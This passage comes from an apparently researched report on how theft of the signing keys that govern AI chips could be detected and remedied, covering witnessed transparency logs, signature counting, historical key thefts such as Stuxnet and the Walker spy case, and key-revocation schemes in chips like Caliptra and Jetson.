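4. To prove that a log of six entries grew to eight without any changes to the first six, the operator supplies hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The first two must combine to give the old root, and all three must combine to give the new one. This is a consistency proof.

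An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one hash.

The tree alone doesn't stop the operator from keeping two logs, one with a forgery for the chip to check and one without it for everyone else. Each log would pass its own tests. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) calls this a split-view attack and notes that the usual defense is a quorum of witnesses.

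A witness is an independent organization that remembers the last tree head it signed. When the log's operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new tree head only if the proof is valid. Anyone who relies on the log requires signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, witnesses don't look at what the entries contain. A witness would therefore sign a tree head that covers a forged license, and someone else has to notice the forgery.

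The right value of *k* depends on how many witnesses a thief might control. Suppose the thief has the log's key and controls *c* witnesses, which will sign both versions of the log. Each honest witness will sign only one version, so the thief has to divide the other *n* − *c* between the two. Both versions can get *k* signatures only if

*c* ≥ 2*k* − *n*

With 15 witnesses and a simple majority of 8, a thief needs only one corrupt witness to split the log. Requiring 10 signatures raises the number to 5. Requiring 12 raises it to 9, but then nobody can log anything usable when four witnesses are out of service. These attacks also rely on misleading honest witnesses, which would attract attention because those witnesses would reject the public log's next tree head. To split the log quietly, the thief needs *k* corrupt witnesses, where *k* is the number of signatures required.

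### Requiring proof before a chip runs

For licenses, the chip's firmware would hold the public keys of the issuer, the log and the witnesses. An owner would load the license along with an inclusion proof and a tree head signed by the log and enough witnesses. The chip could then work offline to do the usual license checks, recompute the root from the proof, and verify the signatures on it.

Issuing daily licenses to one million chips for five years would produce about 1.8 billion log entries. That is between 2<sup>30</sup> and 2<sup>31</sup>, so a proof needs 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1 KB. Much larger logs need only slightly longer proofs.

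| System | Entries over five years | Hashes per proof | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million chips, one license a day | 1.8 billion | 31 | 992 bytes |
| Ten million chips, one license a day | 18 billion | 35 | 1,120 bytes |
| Petrie's 2025 design, two billion licenses a day | 3.7 trillion | 42 | 1,344 bytes |

The signatures can take up more space than the proof. Signatures from the log and ten witnesses add about 700 bytes with Ed25519, a compact, widely used scheme, or about 27 KB with the smallest version of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA. Either size is manageable for a file that someone carries to a data center once a day.

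Checking the proof takes little computing power. *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes a program of about 80 KB that checks log proofs offline on a USB security device with 128 KB of working memory. Checking a proof and then signing a message took about 15 seconds. This would be harder for Petrie's security blocks. Each of these small circuits would need to verify up to 11 more signatures itself, because his design treats a shared controller as untrusted.

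A thief who had only the license key would have to submit every forged license to the log. The issuer could automatically compare new entries with its ledger and discover the theft within minutes, without an attestation report, an inspection or the owner's cooperation. The method would also cover smuggled chips, which random inspections miss, as long as the chips were built to require proof that a license had been logged.

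A thief could log years' worth of licenses for thousands of chips in one night, and even if the issuer discovered the theft quickly, offline chips would accept those licenses until they received a new key. A waiting period would help, and even a chip without a reliable clock could enforce one, because witnesses usually date their signatures. The chip would require two tree heads, one that includes the license and another dated at least a day later. If the issuer spotted a forgery during the wait, the log's operator could stop publishing tree heads while the issuer prepared a new key. Genuine licenses would be delayed too, so owners would need a few days' allowance in reserve. The delay wouldn't suit the 2025 design, in which a chip needs new licenses every time it restarts.

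An offline chip can't check whether its tree head is the latest one or whether the issuer has since disowned an entry, and it has to rely on the witnesses for assurance that everyone else has the same log. But if the chip stores the tree head it last accepted, an inspector can later ask the log's operator for a consistency proof between that tree head and the public log. If the operator can't supply one, someone has either misused the log's key or altered the chip's memory. Valid signatures on the stored tree head would indicate that the key was misused.

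### Logging firmware

For a public log to expose a stolen firmware-signing key, the chip would have to check for proof that firmware was logged before loading it. This check would have to be in the boot code, which the manufacturer fixes permanently at the factory. A firmware demonstration documented on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go software, shows the basic arrangement, in which the device stores a bundle of proofs in flash memory and checks it at start-up. A manufacturer could build this into new chips but couldn't add it to the boot code of chips it has already sold.

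Möller proposes bringing logging to older machines by changing the signing device. His device signs a message only after verifying that the message is already in a log. The machine that receives the firmware still checks an ordinary signature. An intruder who took over the manufacturer's signing service, as DigiNotar's intruder did, would then have to publish malicious firmware in the log before signing it. The device doesn't help if someone has copied the key itself.

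His prototype isn't ready for a manufacturer like NVIDIA. It doesn't support RSA, which NVIDIA's boot check uses, although he thinks it could in principle. It also computes its signing key from a secret unique to the device and from the list of approved logs and witnesses, so the key changes if the device breaks or a witness leaves the list. That is a serious problem when millions of chips accept only the old key.

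Logs would also help governments that share control of firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, their technical report on chips with an added rule-enforcing processor, propose that an update should need signatures from *k* of *n* parties. They note that a party may want to prove it did not sign a particular update, which would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds its key. A log would be almost as useful, because chips that require logging won't load an update that isn't in the log, even if someone has signed it in secret.

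Public logging is easiest for device identity keys, because the chip doesn't have to change. The manufacturer could publicly log each certificate it issues to a chip, and anyone who receives an attestation report could reject chips whose certificates aren't in the log. A thief with the manufacturer's certification key would then have to publish any identities they invented. The manufacturer could spot these by comparing the log with its production records.

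### New keys to steal

A thief might also want to steal a log's own signing key and those of its witnesses. In May 2020, attackers broke into a Certificate Transparency log run by the certificate authority DigiCert through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. Rowley (2020) reported in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the attackers didn't seem to realize they had access to the signing key. But DigiCert assumed they had taken it because it had no proof otherwise.

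Rowley recommended distrusting everything after the last tree head known to be good. Entries under that tree head were still safe, because even someone with the key can't change them without changing the root. But when O'Brien (2020) discussed Chrome's plans in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, someone asked why the cutoff left about 24 hours in which the attackers might have had the key and Chrome would still accept its signatures.

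The theft mattered because browsers accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate, and anyone with the log's key can sign such a promise without adding the certificate. Chips should therefore require an inclusion proof and witness signatures, so that the log's key alone isn't enough to hide a forgery.

Möller also built a prototype device that protects the log's key from misuse. It stores the last tree head and signs a new one only if a consistency proof shows that the log has only been added to. An intruder who took over the log's server couldn't make the device sign a second version of the log. Someone with physical access might be able to, by restoring an old copy of the device's flash memory.

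The log and its witnesses don't help if they use the same signature algorithm as the issuer and someone breaks it. The attacker could then forge every signature the chip checks. Using a different type of algorithm for the log and its witnesses would avoid this, but would require more code in the chip. The chip would also need a way to replace the log's keys, which raises the same difficulties as replacing the issuer's.

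### Keeping licenses confidential

A fully public license log would let competitors count an AI company's chips, estimate how heavily it was using them, and see when it opened a new data center. If device IDs also identified the chip model, competitors could work out the company's computing power. Foreign intelligence agencies would want the same information.

The log can hide most of this by storing only hashes. Sigsum, the log system Möller uses, records a hash of each signed item. A plain hash isn't enough for licenses, because there are so few plausible combinations of device ID, license ID and allowance that an outsider could hash them all to find a match. The issuer should therefore include a long random number in each license. The number of entries would still show roughly how many licenses the issuer grants each day, but the issuer could disguise this by adding dummy entries.

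However, if outsiders see only hashes, only the issuer can recognize a forgery, and it might keep quiet about a theft to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders also couldn't question licenses that the issuer had granted on false applications. To address this, the issuer could give an outside auditor the full licenses under a confidentiality agreement, or publish them later. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar delay in giving regulators access to records of what chips have computed, so that developers worry less about leaking their latest secrets.

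### The certificates nobody noticed

Public logs expose unauthorized signatures only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Fina said it had created them for internal testing and entered the wrong address. All 12 were in public logs, but more than 18 months passed between the first certificate and the first public report that Cloudflare lists.

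Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice unauthorized certificates because it runs certificate logs and offers its customers a service that warns them about certificates they didn't request. But its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also hadn't turned on alerts for all of its own domains, because they were too noisy: its filtering couldn't handle the number of certificates the company legitimately uses.

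Outsiders reported Fina's unauthorized certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before its team saw *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) on a public mailing list. Cloudflare replied in about half an hour, and Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, began blocking the certificates that evening. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used them maliciously. It called the detection "a lucky one" because most software that uses its lookup service doesn't require proof that certificates were logged. Fina could therefore have left them out of the logs and they would still have worked.

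A license log should be easier to monitor than certificate logs are for a company like Cloudflare, because only one organization can legitimately sign licenses. The monitor only has to check that every entry in the log is also in the issuer's ledger. A million licenses a day is about 12 a second, which a single computer can check. The greater danger is that an intruder in the issuer's network also disables the monitor, so a separate organization should run a second one, using a copy of the ledger that the signing system can't alter. The issuer could also test the monitors by occasionally logging a harmless license for a nonexistent chip, leaving it out of the ledger, and timing how long they take to report it.

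### Logs in use by December 2026

Several logs of software and firmware are already running. Those listed by transparency.dev include Sigstore, which records signatures on open-source software; Android Binary Transparency, which covers software for Android phones; and the Linux Vendor Firmware Service (LVFS), which distributes firmware updates. An early network of witnesses monitored all of these.

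Its successor uses small dedicated devices called ArmoredWitness. Trusted custodians hold 15 of them, and the project requires all of the devices' firmware to be logged. But one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network, and the project wants more independent organizations to run witnesses. A government that didn't trust TrustFabric would have good reason to count its 15 devices as one witness.

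Microsoft, which lost a signing key to hackers in 2023, now offers a preview version of a log for software signatures. Microsoft argues that a thief with a signing key would have to avoid the log, which would look suspicious, or leave a permanent record of the attack. It says the same principles apply to firmware and hardware.

NVIDIA's chips also run in at least one service with public logging. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Its servers send attestation reports to the user's device, which can compare the servers' software measurements with a public log, according to Converge Digest. In June 2026, Apple announced it was extending the service to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists NVIDIA and Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip as the foundation. InfoQ reported that the rollout would begin as a preview over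 the summer. Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs on its TPU chips. At launch, Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned to add more transparency later.

In Apple's system, the log protects users because their devices can refuse to send data to a server running unlogged software. The AI chip would still run that software. This works well for privacy, but it wouldn't stop a chip owner with a forged license, who can use the chip without anyone else's device checking the log.

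As of December 2026, no AI accelerator is publicly known to require proof of logging before it loads firmware or starts computing. NVIDIA publishes files containing the hashes that verifiers compare with its chips' attestation reports. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that its attestation service signs these files, and a page on the wiki of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, explains how anyone can list and download them. An outsider could save the list every day and look for unexpected additions. But the signature wouldn't stop an intruder at NVIDIA from sending one customer a different file, whereas a witnessed log would expose the substitution. NVIDIA could add such a log without changing its chips, and customers who check attestation reports could then reject any firmware that wasn't in it.

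## Learning of a theft from intelligence, breach investigations and recovered hardware

Reconciliation and public logs expose a stolen license key through the signatures a thief makes with it. Until the thief uses the key, the issuer can learn of the theft only from traces of the copying or from someone who knows about it.

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a key that governs AI chips, so the historical evidence below comes from thefts of keys that protected Windows drivers, mobile phones and naval radio. The points about signing devices and seized chips are inferences from how those devices and Petrie's designs work.

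### Records at the key's home

A hardware security module can count how often it has signed with each key and log who made each request. The issuer can then compare the count with its ledger of licenses. If the count rose by 30,012 in June and the ledger gained 30,000 licenses, staff have to explain the other 12 signatures. They may be from tests, or from licenses that didn't reach the ledger because of a crash. Staff should record tests and crashes too, so that they can distinguish these signatures from an intruder's.

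A count kept inside the module also survives if an intruder deletes the server's logs. DigiNotar's investigators could have checked their list of false certificates against such a count.

The number of signatures has to be compared exactly with the ledger. Petrie's 2025 design needs about two billion signatures a day for a million chips, so running a thousand chips on unauthorized licenses would take about two million a day. That is 0.1% of the total, too little to notice on a graph of daily traffic, but the count would differ from the ledger by two million. Under the 2024 design, misuse is easier to detect if the issuer signs licenses in one monthly batch, because any signature on another day is suspicious.

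These records reveal misuse of the signing service, but not signatures made elsewhere with a copied key. The copying itself may also leave no trace, depending on where it happens. If staff generate the key on an ordinary computer and then load it into the module, a thief can copy it before the module's log begins. Someone who has rigged the module's random number generator to make the key predictable can also obtain it without the theft appearing in the log.

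A thief could also take the key from a backup. The module may log that staff made the backup, but it can't log what happens to it afterwards. The thief could copy the encrypted file, obtain the means to decrypt it, and put everything back in the safe. A broken seal or an unexplained export in the log would be good evidence of theft, but a clean record is weak evidence that nobody has a copy. Microsoft's long investigation never established how hackers got its key.

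### Seized chips and unexplained data centers

Police or customs officers might seize a smuggled chip that is still computing although the issuer never licensed it. The seizure proves that someone has defeated the restriction, but several methods could produce the same result. An examiner could narrow them down as follows:

1. Before cutting the power, copy the license files on the host computer and whatever the chip will report about its state. In the 2025 design, the security blocks lose their random numbers when the power goes off, and with them the proof that this particular chip used a particular license.
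2. Check each license against the issuer's public key and ledger. A license with a valid signature and no ledger entry points to the license key or the signing service.
3. If there is no such license, compare the firmware with the manufacturer's releases. Unknown firmware with a valid signature points to the firmware-signing key.
4. If the firmware is genuine, look for physical tampering or a software bug that lets the owner skip the license check. In that case, the thief may not have any governance key.

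Seizures can recover smuggled chips that random inspections miss, but only after someone has found them. An unexplained data center is weaker evidence than a seized chip because it may contain older chips that never needed licenses, and overhead images can't show whether it does. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centers, which they warn may be hard to detect, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

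They are more hopeful about whistleblower programs and interviews, which have strong precedent and work for many kinds of claim. Unlike any technical check, these methods can reveal a stolen key that nobody has used, because an employee of the thief's organization can report it.

### What intelligence agencies would do

Aarne and Petrie expect countries that rely on rule-enforcing chips for important agreements to have their intelligence agencies search for violations. Chip tracking starts with the hardware, while agencies would start with whoever has a motive to cheat and try to learn their plans. The authors suggest that agencies might:

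- watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behavior that suggest a secret project
- penetrate other intelligence agencies, militaries and malicious groups
- look in satellite images for new buildings without a clear purpose, and monitor industrial sites that someone could convert into data centers
- investigate companies that look like fronts.

The list covers methods for detecting cheating in general, and most of them would reveal a key theft only after the thief had used the key on a large scale. A state that stole a license key to keep its known data centers running through a cutoff wouldn't need a new building or a front company. Penetrating the organization that holds the stolen key is the only listed method that could find an unused copy. It is also the hardest to rely on when planning, because nobody can guarantee having a source inside that organization.

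Aarne and Petrie think agencies would probably report what they found to an international body, as they have reported undeclared nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency. One of their examples is Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria. This example fits their prediction poorly, because Israel bombed the building before inspectors had seen it. A country that learns of a violation may prefer to deal with it alone.

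The intelligence agencies best able to discover a key theft are also among the most likely to commit one. Aarne and Petrie want background checks on chip factory staff for links to national intelligence agencies. The people who look after governance keys would need the same checks.

### Three thefts and how they came to light

#### The certificates used by Stuxnet

*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet, malware built to reprogram industrial control systems and hide the changes from their operators. To hide itself on Windows computers, Stuxnet installed drivers with valid signatures from Realtek, a large Taiwanese hardware company. The antivirus company Kaspersky dated those signatures to January 25, 2010.

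According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, an antivirus company in Belarus reported the malware on June 17, and the certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16. The next day, according to ESET's *Win32/Stuxnet Signed Binaries* (2010), researchers found another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate from JMicron, a second Taiwanese company. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) reported on July 22 that the certificate matched the one on JMicron's own drivers, which meant that someone had stolen it. VeriSign had also revoked the JMicron certificate.

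So at least 143 days passed between the first known use of Realtek's key and the first report of the malware. The delay from the theft itself was longer, but nobody has established when the thieves took the key. It is also unclear how they took it. Both companies had offices in the same science park, which would fit a physical break-in or a shared insider, but a remote intrusion is also possible. F-Secure, another antivirus company, could only speculate about the method.

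Researchers discovered Stuxnet when they found a program that was hiding files, and only then saw that it was signed with Realtek's certificate. Kaspersky thought that revoking the certificate wasn't feasible, because so much legitimate software depended on it. VeriSign revoked it anyway, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* explains that this only prevented new signatures. Windows still loaded the drivers that the thieves had already signed, without any warning.

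#### The SIM keys

A phone's SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy so that the phone and the network can encrypt calls. The firm that programs the cards has to send the phone company a file of keys. *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010), an internal report by Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, describes how analysts collected these files in transit. They searched intercepted messages for places where the technical names of the key and the subscriber number appeared close together. Companies often sent the files with encryption that GCHQ could break, and sometimes with none.

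GCHQ automated the search and tested it on traffic from December 30, 2009 onward. The first two weeks yielded about 7,800 keys, and in March 2010 the system found a large batch from Somalia that human analysts would probably have missed. Audit records where the keys were made or stored wouldn't have shown these thefts, because GCHQ was copying messages in transit.

GCHQ also claimed to have broken into Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards. GCHQ's *CNE access to core mobile networks* includes a slide saying that the agency had planted malware on several of the company's machines and believed it had "their entire network." The Intercept (2015) published the claim on February 19, 2015, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA). Gemalto's security team began investigating only after reporters contacted the company, and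 at first found no trace of the hack.

Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) said that the two agencies had probably carried out an operation. It now suspected them of two sophisticated attacks that it had noticed almost five years earlier, in June and July 2010. At the time, it hadn't been able to attribute the attacks and hadn't connected them to a theft of keys.

Gemalto denied that the attacks could have led to a massive theft. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks, and that it had never sold SIM cards to four of the 12 phone companies in the documents, including the Somali one. GCHQ's figures partly support this defense. SIM suppliers made up only 38 of the 1,719 associations analysts counted between email addresses and key traffic, which the analysts thought might reflect stronger encryption at those firms. But that count covers intercepted messages,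 not what GCHQ took from inside Gemalto's network.

The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015) quoted several specialists who dismissed Gemalto's investigation. Ronald Prins, who had worked on the DigiNotar case, said a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment was impossible in the time Gemalto took. The cryptographer Matthew Green also rejected Gemalto's claim that stolen keys would be useless against 3G and 4G phones. GCHQ's own counts are strong evidence that it stole SIM keys in bulk, but the evidence that many of them came from Gemalto is much weaker.

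#### The Navy's key lists

John Walker was a US Navy communications specialist who sold the Soviet Union key lists, which gave the settings for the Navy's cipher machines on given dates. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he photocopied a document at his headquarters in October 1967 and took the copy to the Soviet embassy in Washington the next day. His first delivery included the following month's settings for one machine. Walker and two of the KGB officers who ran him agreed that he started in October 1967, though some accounts say 1968.

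The FBI's *The Year of the Spy* says that Walker supplied secrets for more than 17 years and compromised at least a million classified messages. A tip from his ex-wife, Barbara, exposed him. She had found a bag of classified documents within a year of his first visit to the embassy. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an official history of US counterintelligence, says she had often threatened to turn him in.

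She finally spoke to an FBI agent on November 29, 1984. The agent noted that she had been drinking and seemed bitter, and recommended no follow-up, so the Boston office filed his report away. A month later, a supervisor found it during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to the office in Norfolk, where Walker lived. The FBI arrested Walker on May 20, 1985.

Walker later said that he had mostly handed over old key lists and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him.

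#### Comparing the delays

| | Stuxnet certificates | SIM keys | Navy key lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known theft or use | January 25, 2010 (use) | December 30, 2009 (start of GCHQ's trial) | October 1967 |
| Discovery | June 17, 2010 (malware reported) | February 2015 | November 29, 1984 (tip to FBI) |
| Delay | At least 143 days | About five years | About 17 years |
| What revealed it | Researchers examining malware | Leaked documents | The thief's ex-wife |
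| Main dispute | When and how the thieves got the keys | How many keys came from Gemalto | Whether it began in 1967 or 1968, and how many current keys Walker sold |

In all three cases, the organization responsible for protecting the keys learned of the theft from outside. The delays differed partly because the keys had different uses. A thief could use the SIM keys and Navy key lists to read messages without necessarily leaving a trace for the victim to find. The Stuxnet keys were used to sign malware, so the signatures could be found on other people's computers once the malware spread to them.

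A license key is also used to make signatures, but a forged license stays on the thief's own chips, so the theft of the key would probably go unnoticed for longer than five months. The Stuxnet case is a better guide to the theft of a firmware-signing key, provided the thief uses the key to attack other people's chips.

Three cases can't establish a typical delay, and more cases would not fix the main problem, which is that the comparison leaves out undiscovered thefts. Suppose victims discover half of all key thefts within a year and never discover the rest. Anyone who studied only the known cases would conclude that thefts are always discovered within a year. Recent thefts cause a similar distortion. If a key was stolen in 2024 and the theft takes as long to be discovered as Walker's did, it will not enter the record until 2041.

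But the public cases probably also make keyholders look worse at detecting theft than they are, because a company that spots a theft in its own records and quietly replaces the key may never tell anyone.

### Why a careful thief rarely uses the key

Each use of a stolen key risks exposing the theft. If every forged license has an independent 1% chance of discovery, a thief who uses 12 has about an 11% chance of having at least one discovered, and a thief who uses 365 has about a 97% chance. A thief who expects to need the key later therefore has good reason to wait before using it.

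Britain faced this choice in the Second World War, when it could read messages that Germany encrypted with its Enigma machines. It limited knowledge of the source, known as Ultra, to a handful of senior naval officers and required a plausible cover story for any operation based on it. Sinking too many submarines at their remote refueling points might have led Germany to change its ciphers, so "too much success could be disastrous," according to a history of the period quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and the Walkers*.

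The German submarine commander, Karl Doenitz, became suspicious in 1941 because his codebreakers were locating convoys accurately, but the convoys kept changing course at the right moment. The head of naval intelligence repeatedly assured him that nobody could break the ciphers, and the Germans looked for spies instead.

*Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) argues that the US Navy made similar mistakes. Soviet ships kept turning up where they could watch its exercises, and from the early 1970s a senior intelligence analyst, Rich Haver, privately wondered whether the Navy's communications were secure. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. Smith suggests that the NSA, which was responsible for the ciphers, may have been biased against believing they had failed. Replacing the ciphers worldwide would also have been so expensive that people preferred to believe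 they were safe.

A license issuer could make the same mistake, because it would be investigating its own key and confirming a theft would mean re-keying a huge fleet of chips. Smith's main proposal was a permanent committee drawn from several intelligence agencies to follow up unexplained events. For chips, someone other than the issuer would be responsible for investigating such events, for example when a company that has been cut off is still releasing AI models.

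The makers of Stuxnet also seem to have used their keys sparingly. The slides from Texas date the earliest version to June 2009, when its driver had no signature. Packet Storm's *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0* reports that two later pieces of spyware, which many researchers link to the same attackers or their allies, each used a certificate from a different Taiwanese company. When attackers use a new key for each operation, discovering one operation doesn't expose the next.

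A state that has stolen a license key benefits most from using it after the issuer stops licensing the state's chips. Until then, the state can apply for genuine licenses, and forging one would only risk exposing the theft. The absence of forged licenses, even for years, is therefore weak evidence that the key is safe.

### When an agency knows and keeps quiet

Suppose an intelligence service's source inside a rival agency reports that the agency has the license key. If the service warns the issuer and the issuer revokes the key, the agency will want to know why. If it has told only a few people about the key, it will find the source quickly.

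After the Americans caught its spy Walker, the KGB briefed one of its officers, Vitaly Yurchenko, on the case so that he could find out how they had done it. Yurchenko defected in 1985 and told the FBI what he knew, including what he had learned from the briefing.

The KGB had also withheld information from its own allies to protect Walker while he was still active, according to Boris Solomatin, who had recruited him. Solomatin said that Moscow gave North Vietnam little of Walker's intelligence during the war, and only in general terms. Another KGB officer, Oleg Kalugin, maintained that the North Vietnamese did benefit. An intelligence agency that learned of a key theft might well withhold the news from a license issuer, especially a foreign one, to protect its source.

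The agency might also stay silent because the stolen key is useful to it. It could learn where a rival does its secret AI work by watching which chips run on forged licenses. And if the agency or an ally has a copy of the key, the agency won't want the issuer to replace it.

A cover story can make it safer to share the warning. The British attributed intelligence from Ultra to other sources, such as air reconnaissance. An agency could similarly steer inspectors to a data center where they would appear to find a forged license by chance. This doesn't work if the thief hasn't used the key yet. A routine key change would provide better cover, because the key would expire on a date the issuer had announced years before.

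### False claims of theft

A convincing claim to have stolen a key could be enough to disrupt chip licensing, even if the claim is false. Gemalto's market value fell by half a billion dollars at one point after the Intercept's story, and Deutsche Telekom immediately changed the encryption algorithms on the SIM cards it bought from the company. Both happened while people were still arguing about what GCHQ had taken. The story was based on genuine documents, but good forgeries might have had the same effect for a while.

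If the claimant says they have the key, the issuer can test the claim by asking them to sign a random number it has just chosen. A valid signature means they can use the key, and the module's count helps show whether they have a copy or only access to the signing service. A claimant who refuses or fails the test deserves little attention.

The test doesn't work on someone who claims that a third party has the key. A real informant inside a foreign agency couldn't produce a signature either, and would have good reasons not to provide details. A hostile state could therefore do more damage by sending a fake defector than by boasting that it has the key.

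It could also fake the physical evidence. If an accomplice at the issuer deletes a genuine license from the ledger, that license will look like a forgery when investigators find it on a seized chip. A public log would reveal the deletion, because the license would still be listed in it.

Besides causing expense and delay, a false alarm could help an attacker steal a key. A thief with an insider at the issuer but no copy of the current key might start a rumor of theft to make the issuer replace it. The issuer would then have to create a new key, back it up and get its public half onto every chip, and the first two steps would give the thief new chances to copy the key. Smith notes that changing the Navy's ciphers wouldn't have helped while Walker and his accomplice worked in naval communications, because they would have passed the new material to the Soviets at once.

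Whoever controls the key has to decide how much evidence should trigger re-keying. An issuer that already changes its keys on a schedule loses less if it acts on a false claim of theft, because it can make early a change that its staff have practiced and its customers expect.

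## How a chip stops trusting one key and starts trusting another

Whether an issuer or manufacturer can replace a stolen key depends on the chip's hardware. Some chips can stop trusting a key after an update and a restart. Others will accept the stolen key's signatures for as long as the chip works, because their designers left no way to change the key.

The evidence below comes from open specifications and manufacturers' documentation, which describe what hardware is meant to do. There is no public record of anyone revoking a firmware-signing key on AI chips after a theft. The examples also assume that the chip's owner installs the update, which a thief wouldn't do.

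### Three places for a public key

A public key needs protection from substitution, even though anyone may read it. An owner who replaced the issuer's public key with their own could license their own chip.

Petrie's 2025 design stores the license public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes as part of the chip's wiring. He prefers this to writing the key into fuses after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. To change a hardwired key, an attacker would have to physically edit thousands of blocks. The issuer can't change it either, and Petrie doesn't describe a way to replace it. If someone copies the matching secret key, every chip with that wiring will accept the thief's licenses until the chip wears out.

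Fuses allow a limited number of changes. The manufacturer stores hashes of several public keys, uses one key and keeps the rest as spares. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* explains that a networked device can consult a list of revoked keys, but a device without a network can only fall back on keys it already has, so the spares have to be there from the start.

Petrie's 2024 design puts the regulator's public key in the firmware, so a firmware update can replace it. The regulator can generate the new key after the theft and doesn't need to guard a spare for years. However, whoever holds the firmware-signing key controls which license key the chip accepts. The owner also has to raise the rollback counter after the update. Otherwise, someone could reinstall the old firmware, which still has a valid signature and contains the stolen key's public half.

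That counter can run out. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data center chips, requires room for at least 64 steps, which manufacturers are expected to use sparingly. Changing the license key every month for five years would take 60 steps and leave as few as four for security fixes, while changing it every quarter would take 20.

| Where the public key is | How often it can change | Who can change it | What a theft can make permanent |
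|---|---|---|---|
| In the circuit | Never | Nobody | Any theft of the secret key |
| As hashes in fuses | Once per spare | Whoever can sign with a spare and burn fuses | Theft of the last usable key |
| In signed firmware | Until the rollback counter runs out | Whoever holds the firmware-signing key | Nothing, if the firmware-signing key is safe |

The chip uses the public half of the firmware-signing key to decide whether to trust the firmware, so the firmware can't protect that public key, and it has to be stored in the circuit or the fuses.

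### Caliptra's boot check

Caliptra shows in detail how fuses can support several keys. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, comes from an open-source hardware group and covers data center processors, including GPUs. The boot-code volume of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes these checks on new firmware:

1. The firmware file contains two lists of key hashes. One has four elliptic-curve keys. The other has either four ML-DSA keys or 32 keys for LMS, a post-quantum scheme built entirely from hashes. The chip hashes the lists and compares the result with a 384-bit value in its fuses.
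2. The file also contains one full public key from each list, with its position. The chip hashes each key and compares it with the hash at that position.
3. The chip reads its revocation masks, which are rows of fuses with one bit for each key. If the bit for either key is set, the boot fails.
4. The chip verifies one signature with each key. Both must be valid.
5. The chip compares the firmware's version number with the rollback counter, and the firmware itself with hashes that the signatures cover.

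Storing one hash for all the keys saves a lot of space. An ML-DSA public key of the size Caliptra uses is 2,592 bytes, so four of them would need almost 83,000 fuses. But nobody can add a key later, because any change to the lists would change the hash.

A fuller version of Caliptra has room for more keys. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* describes 16 slots, each with its own hash and revocation masks, which would allow up to 64 elliptic-curve keys. By default, the chip uses the first slot that still has at least one unrevoked key of each type. There may be fewer LMS keys than the specification suggests. CHIPS Alliance warns in its fuse documentation that storing each revocation bit redundantly, to guard against faulty fuses, would leave room for 16 or fewer LMS keys.

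Caliptra also lets the chip's owner register keys. The chip then runs only firmware signed with both the manufacturer's keys and the owner's. This protects the owner from someone who has stolen only the manufacturer's keys, but it does not stop an owner who has stolen those keys, since that owner can produce both signatures.

### How many keys a chip can lose

Other manufacturers document much smaller reserves. NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* covers Jetson Thor and Jetson Orin, processors for robots and other small machines. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) covers Versal, a family of reprogrammable chips. Digi, which makes computer modules for industrial equipment, documents a similar scheme.

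| Hardware | Keys for checking firmware | What happens as they run out |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, one slot | 4 elliptic-curve, plus 4 ML-DSA or 32 LMS | The slot stops working when either type runs out |
| Jetson Thor | 16 | The last key is permanent |
| Jetson Orin | 3 | The last key is permanent |
| AMD Versal, primary keys | 3 | A third revocation stops the chip from booting |
| Digi module | 4 | The last key is permanent |

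An Orin can always boot software signed with its permanent key, so a mistake can't disable the product. But if a thief obtains that key, the chip can never reject it. A mistake can disable a Versal chip, because three revocations leave it useless. An owner would probably prefer the Orin's design, and a regulator would probably prefer Versal's.

Versal also has a second level of keys. The primary key approves a secondary key, which signs the software, and AMD allows 255 revocations of secondary keys. The manufacturer can keep the primary key disconnected and use it only to approve replacements. Responding to a theft from the everyday signing system then uses up one of these 255 revocations, rather than one of the two available for primary keys.

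A license issuer could use this arrangement too. The chip would store the public half of a root license key, which the issuer would use only to approve working license keys, each numbered higher than the last. After a theft, the issuer would approve a new working key and send the approval along with the next license. The chip would record the new number and reject keys with lower numbers. This wouldn't work with Petrie's main security block, which has no memory that survives a power cut. After a restart, the block would accept the stolen working key again, so each block would need a few fuses to store the number.

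#### NVIDIA's data center chips

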